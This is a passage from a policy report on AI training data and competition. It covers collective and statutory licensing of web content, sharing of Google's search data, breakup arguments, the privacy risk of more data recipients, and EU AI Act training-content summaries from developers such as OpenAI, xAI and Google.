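Permission does not guarantee payment. Google argued in a June 2026 policy paper that training on the public web is fair use and discussed paying for specialised or non-public content, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Claims AI Training Is Fair Use In New Governance Paper*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) similarly states that the company "does not pursue partnerships solely for access to publicly available data". Small sites with ordinary public pages therefore have little prospect of a private deal.

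A common licence could be collective or statutory. Under collective licensing, many owners appoint one body to negotiate for them. Under statutory licensing, the law permits the use and sets the fee or a way to calculate it, and owners cannot refuse. Music has the longest experience with common licences. ASCAP and BMI, which license public performances of most American songs, have worked under antitrust decrees since 1941, and a federal court sets the fee when they and a customer can't agree. The decrees exist because a body that represents most owners can charge monopoly prices.

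Dividing the money would be harder for web pages than for songs. If AI companies paid $100 million a year, split equally among the 2.20 billion pages in Common Crawl's November release, each page would earn about 4.5 cents. A newspaper with 150,000 pages would get $6,800, far less than the $50 million a year that News Corp receives from OpenAI, and a bicycle shop with 20 pages would get 91 cents. Paying by use would send more to the newspaper. This is feasible for grounding, where software can count the pages it retrieves, but nobody can reliably trace a trained model's answer to particular pages.

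### Conflicts between the measures

Macpherson and Tumadóttir warn that publishers' refusals and licence demands can shut out new developers. A rule that applies only to Google, such as the UK's, avoids most of this problem because it adds no restrictions on anyone else.

Statutory licensing would lower the cost of entry further, particularly if fees rose with a developer's revenue, but it would do so by taking away the right of copyright holders, such as newspapers, to keep their work out of AI products. Where courts find training lawful without a licence, the scheme would add a cost that small developers do not have now.

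Sharing only Google's data could also make search worse for some people. *What should be done about Google's quasi-monopoly in search?* warns that one-sided sharing may spread users over more search engines, leaving each with less data. It recommends that all search engines share data with one another and that users be able to move their search history. The loss looks small if the curve that Allcott and colleagues estimated for Bing also holds for Google. On that curve, a rival would gain half a percentage point of click-through rate each time its data doubled, while Google would lose less than 0.1 points if a tenth of its queries went elsewhere. Results for rare queries could worsen by more than this average.

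### Power, privacy and the choice of recipients

In a 2026 article, Ramzanali and Thayer, who filed a brief in the US appeal, argue that fines and orders to share information have failed and that courts should break Google up. They say Google built its position in AI with cash, computing power and data from an illegal monopoly, and can put Gemini in front of billions of people through its other products. They add that Google profits even if a rival wins, because it invests in Anthropic and sells computing power to OpenAI.

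Some history supports breakups. Watzinger and Schnitzer, in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that telecommunications patenting by US inventors rose by 19% after the government split up Bell in 1984. Making Bell's patents free to use had achieved nothing in that field. But the failures that Ramzanali and Thayer cite come from other cases against Google. Rivals have not yet had a full, usable set of Google's search data, so it is too early to say that sharing the data doesn't work.

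Opponents of sharing answer that wider access also spreads people's private searches, which is Google's main objection in Europe. The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients would be 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 5% with five recipients and 18% with 20. Adding recipients would also increase competition and, under the European rules, lower the price each one pays.

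Another objection is that wider access helps more companies develop advanced AI, including some in rival countries, and that each additional competitor makes it harder for the others to slow down for safety. This objection is weak for click data, which adds little to pre-training and which recipients in Europe are not allowed to use to train general-purpose models. It is stronger for cheap licences for training text, although a developer must still spend far more on computing than on text.

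Eligibility tests are meant to allow competition while keeping out careless or hostile recipients. They also give the regulator power over who can compete. Rejecting a start-up may deprive it of data its competitors have, and approving a careless company may expose millions of searches. Fixed tests, such as a minimum number of users, are predictable but tend to exclude newcomers. A test of whether a foreign government controls an applicant needs judgement and often secret evidence, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a rejection reflects a real security concern or protects a domestic company.

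Google also controls access under the European order, because it handles applications first. Before that order was final, Cooper and Arnao asked for a way to settle disputes and for independent experts to keep testing the data, because Google and its rivals both have a stake in the result. They also noted that the Commission wanted to reduce the risk of identifying people to a "residual level" but didn't say how much risk that was. Without a stated limit, a regulator can justify almost any decision on privacy grounds.

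### What training-data summaries reveal

Governments could choose between these measures more easily if they knew how much AI developers depend on particular crawls. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary includes all large public datasets, the names of crawlers and the period of collection. The official form also has a section for the main domains crawled. The duty began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce it from 2 August 2026, or a year later for models already on sale when the duty began.

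Developers were slow to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by mid-January. The research group AIAL had found 39 when enforcement started (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Its running count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80, along with 46 models that AIAL thinks should have a summary but don't. AIAL gives its best grades to small open projects such as Apertus. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

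The summaries confirm that Common Crawl still matters for frontier models. It is the only public dataset that OpenAI names for GPT-6 Astra, a model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. OpenAI also says its crawled data was collected from March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in 2015, so someone else must have collected the oldest pages. Common Crawl is a likely source, though the summary does not name one.

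xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) names no public dataset, only the company's own crawler, which it dates from January 2024. A crawl that recent can't contain pages that disappeared earlier, so xAI either did without them or got them from a source it left out. In the summary for its open model Gemma 4, Google writes that its crawlers also find information for its search indexes, which confirms the overlap between search and training but gives no amounts. Maynard, who compared the summaries on a personal blog, notes that Google answered only three of the six questions about sources.

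Current disclosures don't show how much a developer depends on Common Crawl. AIAL found that most developers who use Common Crawl don't say which releases they used, and that none lists the websites it crawled. OpenAI and xAI instead describe types of site, in nearly the same words and the same order. The summary for GPT-6 Astra would read the same whether Common Crawl supplied 1% or 90% of the model's text. A developer could show its dependence by publishing the share of training tokens from each large source, which would reveal little about how it filters them.

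Even complete summaries would cover only training. The form has no questions about which search index a chatbot uses for grounding or whose clicks helped rank the results, and the European and US orders are about those assets. A regulator that wants to know how far chatbot makers depend on Google for indexes and click data would have to ask separately.
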